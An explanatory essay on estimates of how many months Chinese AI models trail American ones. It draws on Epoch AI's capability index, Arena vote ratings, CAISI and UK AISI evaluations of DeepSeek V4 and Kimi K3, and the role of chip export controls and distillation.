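The lag is the time between an American model's release and the release of the first Chinese model to match its score. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and scores 125.76. The first Chinese model in Epoch's table to match it is DeepSeek-V2, which came out on 7 May 2024 and scores 125.54. Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag was 420 days, or just under 14 months.

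Without the one-point allowance, the first Chinese model in the table to beat GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from 19 September 2024, and the lag rises to 18 months. The scores are also uncertain, and Epoch's margin of error for GPT-4 runs from about 119 to 130. Even 18 months is less than the two to three years Zhou Hongyi predicted in March 2023.

Epoch made a similar calculation for every day on which it had scores for both countries. It took the best Chinese model available that day, identified the most recent leading American model that the Chinese model had matched, and counted the time since the American model's release. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It ranged from four months to 14, which is how long Chinese models took to match GPT-4. Every model at the frontier in those three years was American.

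The lag shrank to a little over four months with DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025. R1 scores 139.33, above o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released on 12 September 2024. But R1 fell short of the full o1, which scores 142.28 and came out in December 2024. Had R1 matched o1, the lag would have been less than two months.

scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that because companies release models at intervals, a Chinese model's score usually falls between those of two American models. Counting from the weaker model's release overstates the lag, and counting from the stronger model's release understates it. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

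Epoch's table includes no Ernie model, so none of this measures Ernie Bot. The first Chinese model in the table to match GPT-3.5 Turbo is Yi-34B, which the start-up 01.AI released in November 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's launch. But Ernie 3.5 had matched ChatGPT on Chinese-language tests by June 2023, so the table may overstate China's lag that year, at least for people working in Chinese.

### The lag in early 2026

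At the end of May 2026, Epoch AI published a newer comparison between open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and closed ones. That gap is similar to the one between Chinese and American models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower than the closed model's. When it required a strictly higher score, the average lag was six months. The average gap in points was eight, or almost seven months of progress at the frontier's pace since September 2024, which Epoch puts at about 14 points a year.

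Open models had not been catching up with closed models either. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months.

Epoch also revises its scores as new test results come in, which can change a lag it measured earlier. In its late 2025 table, no Chinese model had matched OpenAI's o3, released that April. In the 2026 table, DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 146.46 and o3 scores 147.27, which counts as a match under the one-point rule. DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, so the lag behind o3 is now measured as seven and a half months.

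### Why a lead of 2.7% is not a number of months

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, put the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one at 2.7% in March 2026. In May 2023, the American lead had been between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

These figures are in different units, which partly explains the apparent drop from around 20 to under 3. The older figures are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly. The newer figure comes from Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same request and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a difference of less than 3%.

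A difference of 39 points does have a definite meaning. On a chess-style scale, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model, leaving ties aside, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

People would prefer the American model's answer about 56 times out of 100. This narrow lead is not much wider than the gaps among the top American companies, since Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were all within 22 points of one another.

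The 2.7% is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no comparable meaning because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would cut the American lead to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4%, but neither would change any predicted votes.

Converting even the 39 points into months requires knowing how fast the top rating climbs. They amount to about four months if it climbs ten points a month, or about eight if it climbs five. Votes also measure which answer people prefer, so two models can please voters almost equally even if one is far better at difficult work that voters seldom request.

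The same caution applies to a series of percentages from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The gap was about 3% by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

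China Daily did not explain how the analysts calculated the gap. The July article mentioned LiveBench, a ranking of language models, so the figure probably compares test scores. If so, the gap will shrink as models approach the top of the scale, whether or not the trailing model is catching up. If one model answers 97% of questions correctly and another 94%, the gap is about 3%, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes.

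### DeepSeek and Kimi in government tests

In September 2025, the US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek's models and found that they lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. Two months later, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the start-up Moonshot, to be the most capable Chinese model when it was released, though still behind the leading American models.

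In its 1 May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI expressed the model's lag in months. CAISI (2026) compared the models on nine benchmarks in five fields, using a method borrowed from school testing. The method estimates the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, as if the models were students and the tasks were exam questions. A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a better chance of solving easier ones.

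On this scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 200-point difference means the stronger model's odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

The gap varied greatly by task, as six of the nine benchmarks show.

| Benchmark in CAISI's assessment | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
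|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Public software tasks (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Private software tasks (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would have given a different lag. In contest mathematics alone, the gap was negligible.

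The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. CAISI developed PortBench and the computer security benchmark itself, and PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot check the results. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and Epoch's scores also support CAISI's conclusion. Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, which Moonshot and Zhipu released in April 2026, score 151.6 and 149.9, close to GPT-5's 150. Both performed about as well as DeepSeek V4 on most public benchmarks, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

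Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, made the gap look much smaller. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's general text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted these results with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

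A week later, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less flattering result in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a second test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in software used by the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

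Front-end coding and computer security are narrow skills, so neither result shows how far Kimi K3 trailed overall. The two institutes did not convert their findings into months. AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, however, had shown the lag increasing slightly.

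### Why the estimates differ

The 2026 estimates differ partly because some are measurements and others are judgements. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that before DeepSeek's breakthrough the gap was two or three years, and that it had since narrowed to about two or three months. His earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimates, which never exceeded 14 months. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, gave a range of three to 12 months in *Red Lines* (2026). In late November, Ahmed forecast in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

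Measurements also differ, mainly because different organizations choose the tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old, but in CAISI's it was eight months behind. Both sets of results can be accurate for the tests used, because DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its report and CAISI added others, some of them private. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions, so faulty testing doesn't explain at least that part of the difference.

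Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks this is probably because their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. If so, an index built mostly on public results would understate the lag. This explanation fits the table, where DeepSeek V4 was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software tasks and 16 behind on the private ones.

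American companies also hold back some of their best models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and models without public results cannot enter Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V2 trailed GPT-4 by about 14 months counting from GPT-4's release, but by about 21 months counting from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training it. Chinese companies presumably keep unreleased models too, which would offset part of this effect.

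### Why the lag persists, and why it stays limited

The usual explanation for the lag is a shortage of computing power. American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, out of China. This has left the country with a "large and growing deficit", according to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese laboratories, especially start-ups, have less capital. China's own chips are only a partial substitute. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese state research academy, told China Daily that these chips often use different software systems, so developers lose time adapting models to each one. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, but CFR reports that US officials believe the company trained it on smuggled Nvidia chips.

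Followers have advantages that limit how far they fall behind. Training methods improve over time, so matching an existing model takes much less computing power than building the original did. By Epoch's estimates, DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V2 with about a twentieth of the computation OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Chinese companies can also build on one another's published models. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes open development as central to China's approach, in contrast to the American reliance on computing power.

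Some of the catching up may come from distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House and the leading American laboratories accuse Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this without permission. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) counters that distillation is widely accepted in the industry. A company can copy a rival's answers only once it has access to the rival's model, so distillation can shorten a lag but is unlikely to put the follower ahead by itself. If American companies block it while the chip controls hold, the lag could lengthen again. Ahmed names both pressures in his warning about nine months.
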